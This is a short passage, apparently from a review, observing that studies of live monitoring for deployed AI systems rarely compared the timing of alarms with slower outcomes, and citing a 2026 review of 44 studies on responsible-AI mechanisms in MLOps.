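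None of these studies, even in the most advanced field, compared the dates of a live monitor's alarms with the dates when the slow outcomes would have justified the same conclusions. The problem extends beyond these three uses of AI. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical mechanisms for responsible AI, including monitoring. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic conditions or over long periods.
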